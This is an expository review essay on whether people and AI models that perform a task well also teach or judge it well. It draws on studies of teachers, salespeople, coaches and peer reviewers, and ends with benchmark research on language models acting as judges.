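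Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the ranking task with 40 trainees, split into halves by their scores on an algebra test. By Lo's criterion, 18 of the 20 stronger trainees fitted the blind-spot pattern, compared with 11 of the 20 weaker ones. But the criterion doesn't clearly separate the blind spot from the correct belief that arithmetic is easier than algebra. Lo compared each trainee's ranking with one that puts all the arithmetic problems before all the algebra problems, and equations before words within each kind. Both groups of ninth-graders did better at arithmetic, and a trainee who expected this but ordered the formats at random would have an average correlation of 0.77 with Lo's ranking. Even a trainee who put stories first and equations last within each kind would have a correlation of 0.54.

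The stronger trainees' rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the "blind" ranking after Lo removed two outliers, and the weaker trainees' averaged 0.42. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in what the two groups believed. But much of the stronger group's agreement with the "blind" ranking probably came from being right about arithmetic. A low correlation isn't a sign of insight either, because trainees who ranked the problems at random would average zero.

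Better evidence comes from comparing teachers' rankings with students' results, as Nathan and colleagues did with 105 practising teachers. The ranking from the 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, agreed with the students' results about as closely as one that puts 13 of the 15 possible pairs of problems in the right order. The ranking from the 39 high-school teachers was unrelated to the students' results. High-school teachers reasoned that equations are "pure math", whereas a student must translate a story into an equation before solving it. Middle-school teachers thought students were more likely to invent their own methods that did not need symbols. But these teachers also work with younger pupils and may have learned this by watching them. That objection applies less to the studies of trainees, who have had little chance to learn from pupils of their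 own.

Nathan and colleagues attribute the blind spot to how practice changes thinking. A novice works through a problem in deliberate steps and can remember and describe them. With practice, some of the steps become automatic, and the expert no longer has a memory of them. Polanyi made a similar point about the cyclist who cannot explain how she keeps her balance.

But losing sight of the steps would not by itself make equations look easier than story problems. Lo points out that strong problem-solvers who relied on their own experience would rate an equation and a story problem as about equally difficult if both involved the same quantities. Textbooks may be a better explanation. Nathan and Koedinger (2000) found in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* that the predictions of teachers and education researchers closely matched a view implicit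 in common textbooks. People who have studied more mathematics have usually read more of those books, so they may have picked up a mistaken theory of learning along with the mathematics. If so, it should be possible to correct the mistake by showing them students' results.

Experts also misjudge how long novices will take, and that error seems harder to correct. OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?* describes a 1999 study in which Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would need for basic tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. Few people had used one at the time. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time. Experts' predictions did not improve when Hinds asked them to think back to when they were learning, or when she gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have.

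The experts in Hinds's study broke the task into as many steps as beginners did, but they misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. They had not forgotten any steps, though we might expect them to if their skill had become automatic.

*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* distinguishes calibration, which is getting the overall level of difficulty right, from resolution, which is telling hard items from easy ones. A teacher who always expects lessons to take half as long as they do has poor calibration, but can learn to double the estimate. If a teacher has poor resolution and thinks story problems are harder than equations, when students find the reverse, the extra time will go to the wrong problems.

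### Instructions from experts and from beginners

In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) studied the instructions that experts and beginners gave novices for wiring electronic circuits. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners did, and fewer concrete ones.

In a second study by Hinds and colleagues, novices who had a beginner's instructions did better at the task those instructions described, but novices who had learned from experts did better on a different task of the same general kind. Hinds and colleagues think the abstract ideas in the experts' instructions helped novices apply what they had learned from one circuit to the next.

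Whether experts or beginners teach better can depend on when and how learners are tested. A beginner who says which wire goes into which socket helps a novice get the circuit working sooner. An expert who explains what the circuit does may leave the novice confused for a while but better prepared for a circuit that nobody has explained. Players in Levari and colleagues' experiment used the advice only on the game it was written for, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of this kind.

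### Weak performers as judges

Experiments on judging suggest the opposite. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills needed to do a task well are often the same ones needed to recognise whether anyone has done it well. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and students decided whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to grade five of their classmates' tests, estimating how many answers were right on each.

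The top students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. Over the five tests, the top students were off by a total of 9.2 questions and the bottom students by 17.4, or about 1.8 and 3.5 per test. The total error is a little unfair to the weak graders, because it also rises when a grader is generally too generous or too strict. If the scores followed a bell curve, a grader who gave every test the class average of 13.3 without reading it would have been off by only 10 or 11 questions in total. The correlation isn't affected by overall generosity or strictness, and it was still higher for the top students. The bottom students could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, since their correlation was well above zero.

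Grading a grammar test favours carry-over about as much as any task could. A person can grade a multiple-choice answer by solving the question again, so judging takes the same knowledge of grammar as performing. Kruger and Dunning make a similar point when they discuss the limits of their argument. They write that knowing grammar or logic makes a person competent at it, whereas many basketball coaches understand the game thoroughly but could never dunk. Art appraisers can likewise judge fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. The comparison gives some support to Ryle's view that a judge needs a minimum of competence, but it leaves out the middle half of the class, so it cannot show whether an excellent grammarian judges better than a good one.

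Kruger and Dunning's last study is more informative about cause and effect because the researchers changed people's skill instead of comparing people who already differed. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles of one type. In each puzzle, students saw four cards and a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on its front has an odd number on its back, and had to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. A random half then took a lesson of about ten minutes on solving such puzzles, while the others did something unrelated. Finally, everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong.

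Students who had the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 6.3 for the rest. In the bottom quarter, the difference was larger, 9.3 against 3.5. These students had solved only 0.3 puzzles each on average, so they would have scored about 9.7 by marking every answer as wrong. Teaching them to solve the puzzles therefore improved their judging, mainly by helping them see that they had failed. But learning to solve one type of puzzle immediately before marking answers to it is much like having an answer key. The students might have improved much less at judging logical arguments in general.

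The paper is better known for claiming that weak performers greatly overestimate themselves. On a separate logic test, students in the bottom quarter scored better than 12 per cent of their classmates on average (the 12th percentile), but guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile. An essay in Fortune (2023) objects that comparing people's guesses with their percentiles grossly exaggerates the error. The bottom quarter averages about the 12th percentile on any test, and students in the top quarter guessed that they were only at the 68th. People near the bottom have far more room to guess too high than too low.

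Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that if it were the whole explanation, the top quarter should underestimate themselves by as much as the bottom quarter overestimate, whereas across their studies the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. But the errors could be uneven even if neither group had more insight than the other. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile because most people think they are a bit above average, the bottom quarter would be more than 50 points too high and the top quarter only a little over 20 points too low. The logic lesson is a better reply, since students in the bottom quarter who received it lowered their guess of how they ranked on their own test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd.

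Even if the objection about self-assessment is right, it does not apply to the grading study. The graders estimated other people's scores, and Kruger and Dunning compared those estimates with the actual number of right answers.

Greater skill does not always make a judge better at catching mistakes. In *Don't overthink it* (2022), experts and novices looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts did not find errors more often than underperforming ones, and if anything they missed more, but they were better at recognising error-free diagrams. They may simply have been more inclined to answer "no error", which would produce this pattern even if they were no better at telling good diagrams from bad. Such leniency saves time if nearly all the diagrams are sound, but it is dangerous if a missed error would have serious consequences.

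### Short tasks and untrained advisers

The word-game advisers wrote their advice once, for strangers, and never saw anyone try to use it. That is a fair test of the advice people find in a manual or a magazine, but it leaves out most of what a coach does. This is a serious omission if the best lesson depends on the learner, as in Goldman and Kearns's theory. Experiments with written advice can't show whether a strong player who watched a beginner miss the same kind of word three times would give more useful advice than a weak player, or would just point out the word.

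The researchers also had not trained the advisers to give advice. Levari and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that performing better for a few minutes does not automatically make someone a better adviser, but it is not evidence that skill is useless to a person who is also learning to teach. Knowing many good tips might help someone who has learned to choose one and leave out the rest.

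One of the trainees Lo interviewed had a high algebra score and still expected students to find word problems easier than equations. One case can't establish how common this is, but it does show that advanced knowledge need not produce the blind spot. Schools also try to teach pedagogical content knowledge, the knowledge of how people learn and misunderstand a particular subject, which the word-game advisers had no reason to have. To find out what skill at the task adds, an experimenter would have to give strong and weak performers the same training in teaching, let them work with learners for weeks, and then test those learners on both familiar and new problems.

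## Field studies of teachers, managers and coaches

Schoolteachers, unlike the advisers in the word-game experiment, have trained to teach and spend months with the same learners. If knowing a subject well helps them teach it, pupils should learn more from teachers who know it better.

### What teachers know beyond the subject

Lee Shulman, an educational psychologist, introduced the idea of pedagogical content knowledge in a lecture in 1985. Research on teaching then mostly concerned general matters such as managing a class. The few researchers who considered how well teachers knew their subject usually measured it by university courses taken or grades. Shulman argued that teachers need a kind of subject knowledge that other experts in the subject don't. It includes the examples, analogies and explanations that make a topic clear to someone else. It also includes what makes a topic easy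 or hard, and what ideas pupils of a given age already have about it.

Ball, Thames and Phelps (2007), in *Content Knowledge for Teaching*, object that over the next two decades writers stretched the term to cover nearly anything a teacher might know. To pin it down, they analysed recordings of mathematics lessons, including a whole year in one third-grade class, and asked what mathematics the teacher's work required. They ended up with four kinds of knowledge. One of their examples is a pupil who subtracts 168 from 307 and gets 261:

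| Kind of knowledge | What it allows a teacher to do |
|---|---|
| Common content knowledge | Work out that the answer is 139, so 261 is wrong |
| Specialised content knowledge | Work out that the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger in every column (3 − 1, 6 − 0, 8 − 7) |
| Knowledge of content and students | Recognise the mistake at once, as one that many beginners make |
| Knowledge of content and teaching | Choose the next examples and put them in a useful order |

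An accountant needs only the knowledge in the first row. A teacher with only that knowledge can mark the answer wrong but does not know what to tell the pupil, who will presumably repeat the mistake and answer 45 when asked for 52 − 17.

Ball and colleagues were surprised by how much of a teacher's work is purely mathematical. Working out the rule that led a pupil to answer 261 to 307 − 168 takes a kind of reasoning that most adults never have to do, but no knowledge of children. The same is true of assessing the method of a pupil who takes 8 from both numbers and calculates 299 − 160. Someone who checks the answer by solving the problem again will see that 139 is right and accept it. A teacher also has to decide whether the method works for every pair of numbers (it does), because the pupil will use it again.

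Ball and colleagues also retell the case of Ms. Daniels, a student teacher whom a child asked why dividing by a fraction means turning it upside down and multiplying. She could divide fractions herself, and had taken two years of calculus and courses in proof and modern algebra, but she could not explain why the rule works. She had learned it without ever needing to know the reason. This differs from an expert blind spot, since she could see what puzzled the child.

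### Teachers' knowledge and pupils' progress

In *Effects of teachers' mathematical knowledge on student achievement* (2005), Hill, Rowan and Ball tested whether pupils learn more mathematics from teachers who know more of it. They studied 115 American elementary schools, most of them in cities and many in poor neighbourhoods. The 1,190 first-graders and 1,773 third-graders in the study took a standard mathematics test twice, about a year apart. Their 699 teachers answered up to 30 multiple-choice questions. Fourteen of the questions tested common knowledge, such as which power of ten equals one, and the other sixteen tested specialised knowledge, such as whether a pupil's unusual way of multiplying 35 by 25 would work for any two whole numbers.

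Pupils learned more from teachers who scored higher, gaining roughly two extra points for each additional standard deviation in the teacher's score. This is equivalent to half to two-thirds of a month of additional progress.

Most of the benefit came from avoiding the weakest teachers. In first grade, pupils of the bottom fifth of teachers gained nearly 10 points less than pupils of the top tenth, compared with an average gain of 58. Above the bottom fifth, teachers' scores had little systematic relation to pupils' gains. The pattern was more gradual in third grade, where the bottom 30 per cent of teachers did worse than the top 40 per cent. Hill and colleagues suggest that only the weakest teachers have trouble with first-grade mathematics, while third-grade material can also challenge teachers with moderate knowledge.

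Hill and colleagues gave the same teachers a similar test about teaching reading, to check whether the high scorers in mathematics were simply better teachers in general. Reading scores did not significantly predict students' gains in mathematics, and taking them into account hardly changed the effect of mathematical knowledge. The mathematics test therefore measured something at least partly specific to mathematics. Qualifications were a poor guide to it, because teachers' scores on the mathematics test had almost no relation to their certification or to the number of mathematics courses they had taken.

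The test did not cover all of Shulman's idea, however. Hill and colleagues left out questions about how pupils think because these had performed poorly in trials. In Ball and colleagues' terms, the test measured common and specialised mathematical knowledge together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

*Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of 181 German teachers and 4,353 pupils in 194 classes. The teachers took separate tests of subject knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge. In one question on the subject test, they had to say whether 0.999… equals 1, and why. On the pedagogical test, they had to explain in as many ways as possible why (−1) × (−1) = 1, and to sketch a parallelogram whose area pupils might fail to find even if they knew the formula, such as one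 that leans so far that its height falls outside the shape. The pupils took mathematics tests at the end of ninth grade and again at the end of tenth.

Baumert and colleagues adjusted for the pupils' earlier results, mental ability and family background, and for whether the school was in the academic track. A class's results rose by 0.42 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the teacher's pedagogical content knowledge, and by 0.30 for each standard deviation of subject knowledge. These figures describe differences between classes, which are much smaller than the differences between pupils in the same class. For individual pupils, a two-standard-deviation difference in a teacher's pedagogical content knowledge had an effect of between 0.33 and 0.46 standard deviations, about as much as the average pupil gained in the whole year (0.35).

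Teachers with more pedagogical content knowledge also set tasks that demanded more thought, and their pupils reported more help and patience from them. Subject knowledge had practically no relation to either, though teachers with more of it tended to set tasks at the level of the tenth-grade curriculum.

The 0.30 effect found for subject knowledge may partly or wholly reflect pedagogical content knowledge. Baumert and colleagues analysed each kind of knowledge in a separate model, and the two test scores had a correlation of 0.79 after allowing for measurement error. If subject knowledge helped pupils only because teachers who have more of it also tend to have more pedagogical content knowledge, its expected effect would be very roughly 0.79 × 0.42, or 0.33, which is close to the observed figure.

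A comparison of training programmes suggests that teachers do need subject knowledge. Teachers in Germany's academic schools had taken about a third more mathematics courses than teachers in other schools, and had taken them alongside mathematics students. They scored 1.26 standard deviations higher on subject knowledge and 0.43 higher on pedagogical content knowledge, although they had taken no more courses in teaching methods. Teachers who had trained in the former East Germany knew about as much mathematics as those in the non-academic programme but scored 0.60 standard deviations lower on pedagogical content knowledge. So more mathematics seems to help teachers acquire pedagogical content knowledge, but teachers who know similar amounts of mathematics can differ a great deal in how much they acquire. None of these gaps narrowed with years of service, which suggests that ordinary classroom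 experience does not make up for what training leaves out.

### Knowing the wrong answer as well as the right one

Science teaching is a clearer test, because many pupils start with a specific misconception. For *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013), Philip Sadler and colleagues gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 middle-school teachers and their 9,556 pupils. The teachers answered each question and predicted which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

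One question was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17 per cent of pupils chose the right answer, that it turns into invisible gases, and 59 per cent thought that all of it melts and drips to the bottom of the holder. On twelve of the questions, including this one, at least half of the pupils who answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On the other eight, the wrong answers were more varied.

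Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, report how much pupils gained over the year, in standard deviations of their scores at the start:

| The teacher knew | Questions without a dominant wrong answer | Questions with one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The right answer only | 0.77 (whether or not the teacher could predict pupils' mistakes) | 0.40 |
| The right answer and the popular wrong one | | 0.56 |

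A teacher who knew the science was enough when pupils had no strong idea already. But when most pupils believed that wax drips away, a teacher's knowledge of the right answer made almost no difference unless the teacher also knew what the pupils believed. This fits Goldman and Kearns's theory, in which the right lesson depends on what else the learner might believe.

Teachers answered 82.5 per cent of the twelve science questions correctly but predicted their pupils' most common wrong answer only 42.7 per cent of the time. Even when they knew the right answer, they predicted the common wrong one in only about half of cases.

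Teachers who know their pupils' mistakes may also be better teachers in other ways, which could explain their pupils' gains. The study's question-by-question design partly addresses this problem. Sadler and Sonnert report that a teacher's grasp of electrical circuits, and of what pupils get wrong about them, had little to do with how well the same teacher's pupils learned about chemical reactions. A generally gifted teacher should have done well on both. Years of experience did not explain the results either. But the teachers were volunteers, and fewer than a third of those who first signed up provided usable data. Pupils who did badly on four reading and arithmetic questions also made no significant gains on the twelve harder questions, whatever their teacher knew. They may have misread the questions or not tried.

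Sadler and Sonnert also conclude that teachers need subject knowledge to know pupils' misconceptions, because teachers who got a question wrong almost never named the popular wrong answer. This result is partly due to the test's design, since most of these teachers had chosen the popular wrong answer themselves, believing it was right, and could hardly name it as the pupils' mistake. Baumert and colleagues' comparison of training programmes is better evidence for the same conclusion.

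None of the three studies assigned pupils to teachers at random, so unmeasured differences between classes could have affected the results. Their findings still agree fairly well on where subject knowledge matters. Pupils learn less when their teacher cannot reliably do the mathematics or science at the level of the lesson. Beyond that level, more of the same knowledge seems to add little by itself, and the gains come from knowing what mistakes pupils make and how to address them. Even in elementary school, the level required may include explaining why a procedure works.

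### Salespeople, basketball coaches and peer reviewers

Outside schools, few employers test what a supervisor knows, so researchers have to use records of how well supervisors did the work before they began to supervise it.

Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue used sales data from 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011 to test the Peter Principle, Laurence Peter's suggestion in 1969 that organisations promote people for doing one job well until they reach a job they do badly. They measured a manager's quality by the effect on subordinates' sales. A manager may inherit a good team, but many subordinates had also worked under other managers, so the researchers could compare the same person's sales under different bosses, according to Chicago Booth's *Best salespeople don't make best managers*.

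In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2019), Benson, Li and Shue report that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 per cent more likely to be promoted in a given month. Among those promoted to manager, though, the better sellers made worse managers. Subordinates' sales grew by 7.5 per cent less under a manager who had sold twice as much before promotion. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* points out that firms may accept some bad managers in order to give salespeople a reason to work hard.

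Amanda Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald found the opposite in basketball. Their 2011 paper, *Why do leaders matter?*, covered about 15,000 games in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league. Teams won more often under coaches who had been outstanding players, typically some twenty years earlier, than under other coaches. The relation remained after the researchers adjusted for each team's spending on players and for lasting differences between teams. These adjustments matter because richer or stronger teams might be more likely to hire famous former players.

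The closest field evidence on judging comes from medical publishing. Michael Callaham and John Tercier (2007) studied reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors rate every review for quality. They surveyed about 300 experienced reviewers on their training and careers, and compared the answers with ratings of nearly 3,000 of their reviews. Academic rank, formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, and experience of running funded research did not reliably predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked at university hospitals and those within about ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better, but all the predictors were too weak for an editor to use in picking good reviewers.

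### Why the results disagree

Earlier success is associated with worse supervision in sales and better supervision in basketball, but has little association with the quality of judging in medicine. The findings probably differ partly because of who was included in each study.

A firm observes how people manage only after it has promoted them. Suppose a firm has 400 salespeople, and that selling and managing go together strongly:

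| | Would manage well | Would manage badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sells well | 150 | 50 |
| Sells badly | 50 | 150 |

Suppose a firm has 200 good sellers, 75 per cent of whom would make good managers, and 200 poor sellers, 25 per cent of whom would. The firm can see who sells well and who would manage well, and it promotes everyone who has at least one of these qualities. Its new managers are all 200 good sellers, of whom 75 per cent manage well, and 50 poor sellers, all of whom do. Because the firm promotes poor sellers only if they show promise as managers, a study of its managers alone would find that poor sellers manage better, although the reverse is true in the whole workforce.

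Benson, Li and Shue know this, and their argument depends on it. If firms chose managers purely for their promise as managers, weak and strong sellers who barely won promotion should manage about equally well. When the weak sellers manage better, the firms have probably held them to a higher standard. The finding is therefore good evidence that firms give sales too much weight when they choose managers. It is much weaker evidence that being good at selling makes someone worse at managing, and it is compatible with some carry-over among salespeople as a whole.

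The same reasoning makes the basketball result more impressive. If clubs sometimes hire former stars because they were stars, while coaches who never played at the top have to earn the job by coaching well, then selection should make the former stars look worse, yet they did better. Selection could still favour them if the best former players can also hold out for a promising team, and adjusting for a team's payroll and usual strength removes only some of that advantage.

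Another possible cause is range restriction, which weakens a correlation when everyone in a study is similar. If the correlation in the whole population is ρ, and selection shrinks the spread of the first skill to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation among those selected becomes

ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If selection halves the spread of skill, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, assuming the relation is linear and equally tight throughout. Selection probably narrows the spread among medical reviewers, because journals invite people who already look qualified. A comparison of all doctors, or of doctors and laypeople, would surely show that medical training helps.

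Baumert and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much range restriction matters. Teachers in academic schools varied less in pedagogical content knowledge than teachers elsewhere (standard deviation 0.76 versus 0.96), and the link between that knowledge and pupils' results was weaker in academic schools (0.29 versus 0.54). By the range restriction formula, the narrower spread would reduce the link only from 0.54 to about 0.45. The rest of the gap may be chance, since the difference between the two links was not statistically significant, or stronger pupils may depend less on their teacher.

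Range restriction of this kind can shrink a correlation but cannot turn a positive one negative, so it does not explain the sales result. It can hide a relation completely if the relation exists only at the bottom of the skill range. If the schools in Hill and colleagues' study had refused to hire the least knowledgeable fifth of first-grade teachers, the researchers would have found little connection between what the remaining teachers knew and what pupils learned. A personnel manager might then have wrongly concluded that mathematical knowledge doesn't matter for teaching six-year-olds, because the hiring rule had already excluded the teachers whose lack of it held pupils back.

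The studies also differ in what they count as skill. A salesperson's record depends on persuading customers, but a sales manager spends much of the day on other work, such as dividing up tasks and helping colleagues close deals. Benson, Li and Shue also counted how many colleagues each worker had shared sales with, and found that workers with more of this experience tended to make better managers. An NBA player's career is closer to coaching, because players read opponents, follow tactics and spend years watching professional coaches. Some of what Goodall and her colleagues attribute to expert knowledge of the game could be knowledge of coaching that only players get the chance to pick up. Rank and grants have even less in common with the work of a reviewer. Callaham and Tercier found that these credentials are a poor guide to reviewing, but they did not measure the quality of the reviewers'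 own research, so better researchers may still be better reviewers.

Finally, the outcomes differ in how directly they measure teaching or judging. Pupils' test gains measure teaching fairly directly. A basketball team can win because its coach improves the players, picks the right starters, or is a former star whom good players want to work for. Subordinates' sales similarly reflect both coaching and decisions about who gets which customers. Editors may rate a review highly for being clear, courteous and thorough without knowing whether the reviewer missed a fatal error in the paper.

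## Benchmark studies: do models that solve better also judge better?

A firm finds out how well a salesperson manages only after promoting them, but a researcher can test any AI model on both solving and judging. The model answers a question and, in a separate conversation, judges someone else's answer to it. If the benchmark has known answers, the researcher can score both. Even so, the first studies to compare the two skills reached conclusions that seemed to conflict.

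### Early results

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that language models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowd workers decided whether it was correct. In the other, the model picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 sets both models did.

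How accurately the models picked the right answer depended heavily on what the wrong options were. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of an article when the alternatives were about something else, but did so only 19 per cent of the time when the alternatives were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with both kinds of alternative.

The "human" writing scores in this comparison come from the benchmarks' reference answers, while different people, crowd workers, did the picking, so the study cannot show that a person who writes well also picks well. Because it compares models with people, it also does not establish whether models that write better pick better. GPT-3.5 often showed the pattern more strongly than GPT-4 did, so picking may well have improved along with writing.

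Two papers from 2025 compared models with one another. Tan and colleagues, who built a benchmark for model judges called JudgeBench, reported a strong correlation between solving and judging. Zeng and colleagues found that models were worse at marking reasoning than at solving, and argued that the two abilities do not necessarily go together. Both findings could be true, although Lin and colleagues present them as conflicting. For example, if every model scored 20 points lower at judging than at solving, the two scores would still correlate perfectly.

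### Solving and judging the same question

Both papers had looked only at overall scores, so Lin and colleagues also examined individual questions. Three fairly weak models answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, which included school mathematics, creative writing and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Eleven judges, most of them stronger, answered the same questions and separately marked each of the weak models' answers as correct or incorrect. On overall scores, the better solvers were generally the better judges, as Tan and colleagues had found.

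For each question, Lin and colleagues then recorded three yes-or-no facts: whether the judge solved it (G), whether the judge's verdict was correct (J), and whether the answer it judged was right (A). The last of these can create a misleading link between the other two, because a lenient judge does well on easy questions, where most answers are right. A partial correlation removes this influence:

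r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] ÷ √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

Suppose solving correlates with judging at 0.4 and with the answer being right at 0.4, while judging correlates with the answer being right at 0.5. The partial correlation between solving and judging, controlling for whether the answer is right, is then 0.25.

Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations, one for each judge on each of three datasets. All are positive, but 25 are below 0.3 and none is above 0.5. The correlations for school mathematics are the least reliable, because the best judges failed almost none of those questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has far more questions, the correlations range from 0.13 to 0.29.

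Lin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its solving ability seems too strong. If a judge solves 70 per cent of questions and judges 80 per cent of answers correctly, with a correlation of 0.25 between the two, it judges correctly on 87 per cent of the questions it solved and 65 per cent of the others. That difference would matter to anyone relying on the judge. However, using the figures from the example in the theory section, a judge that always solves the problem again and compares answers would have a partial correlation of about 0.83, far higher than that of the judges in this study.

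One reason is that the judges are lenient. If a judge accepts nearly every right answer, being able to solve the question can improve its judgments only of wrong answers. On average, each judge accepted a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. On creative writing, where human preferences took the place of right answers, the excess was 23 to 36 points. Large models such as Llama 3.1 405B judged only around 60 per cent of wrong answers correctly, even on MMLU-Pro questions they had solved.

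Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. Some increase was almost certain, because the verdict now depended partly on whether the two answers matched. On MMLU-Pro, however, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could solve more than half of the questions, because a judge with a wrong reference tends to reject right answers. The main benefit of the method is that a model's solving score becomes a much better guide to how well the model will judge. Lin and colleagues did not test the method on choosing between two responses.

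### Judges that do not use what they know

Sun and colleagues did ask judges to choose between two responses, one right and one wrong. This removes the problem of leniency, because a judge cannot accept both. Their results for four of twelve models, averaged over MMLU-Pro, a set of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, were:

| Model | Questions solved | Judged correctly | Judged correctly when told the answer | Judged wrongly, out of those solved |
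|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 94.4% | 16.0% |

"7B" and "32B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The DeepSeek versions were trained on the outputs of a model that reasons at length before answering.

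The best solver in the table is also the best judge, but the two rankings don't match exactly. The smaller DeepSeek model solved more questions than the larger Qwen model but judged slightly worse. On the science questions, it solved 60 per cent but chose the better response only 46 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The last column is the solve-to-judge gap. Sun and colleagues' figures can also be used to calculate the missing comparison, which is how well the models judged questions they could not solve. On MMLU-Pro, the twelve models judged correctly on 64 to 87 per cent of the questions they had solved, and on roughly 50 to 64 per cent of the others. Every model did better on the questions it could solve, by 6 to 30 percentage points. Expressed as correlations, these differences are between about 0.06 and 0.31, close to what Lin and colleagues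 found on the same exam with a different method. Although the two papers describe their results differently, both found that models judge better on questions they can solve, but that solving a question is far from a guarantee of judging it correctly.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows that a model can solve a problem correctly and still misjudge answers to it. In the problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point on y = f(x). Substituting the numbers gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly, but as a judge it praised a response that had wrongly halved the 4 and reached a sum of 4, and it criticised the response that gave 10.

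When Sun and colleagues supplied the correct answer, only the larger models' scores rose to about 95 per cent (92.6 to 96.5). The smaller models scored between 82.6 and 91.5 per cent. So having the right answer is nearly enough to judge these questions, although small models still make a fair number of mistakes when comparing it with the responses. The test does not show that a model's own solving ability would help as much, because a judge can use a supplied answer without being able to solve the question, as someone who knows no chemistry can mark a chemistry quiz with an answer sheet.

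To narrow the solve-to-judge gap, Sun and colleagues made the judge write its own solution before giving a verdict. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, giving half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. (For tasks with no single right answer, a separate reward model scored the solution.) The gap fell from 37.3 to 21.1 per cent, and average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 67 to 73 per cent. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the gap less, to 30.4 per cent. Rewarding only the solution increased it to 44.5 per cent and made the model a worse judge. Apparently the model had to learn to use its solution when judging, as well as to write one.

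### Judging what a model cannot do itself

Several studies from 2026 look more closely at cases where a judge could not have done the work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, many of which were about software. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash try to repair each answer, with and without a hint from a simulated user.

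They next had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of repairs by a smaller model, in which only one repair had fixed the error. It preferred the successful repair 87.7 per cent of the time when it could fix the error without a hint, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it needed one. A preference for its own work cannot explain the difference, because another model wrote both repairs. The difficulty of the errors might explain it, because a subtle error is harder both to repair and to notice. Still, 72.2 per cent is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the judge could often recognise a repair that it could not have made without a hint.

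In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught small open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. This training used only statements of the facts, with no practice questions. In all four model families, the models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the facts themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models also kept the ability to recognize true statements longer than the ability to supply the facts.

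To look for the same pattern in larger models, Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. Part of this difference is luck, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct basketball score. Even so, the model's judgments were useful where its answers were unreliable. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 would accept only the correct score about 70 per cent of the time, only the wrong one about 2 per cent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

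This suggests that judging a factual answer takes the same kind of knowledge as giving it, but less of it, as recognising a name takes less than recalling it. Sun and colleagues' judges did little better than chance on exam questions they could not solve, probably because those questions require reasoning, which a vague memory cannot replace.

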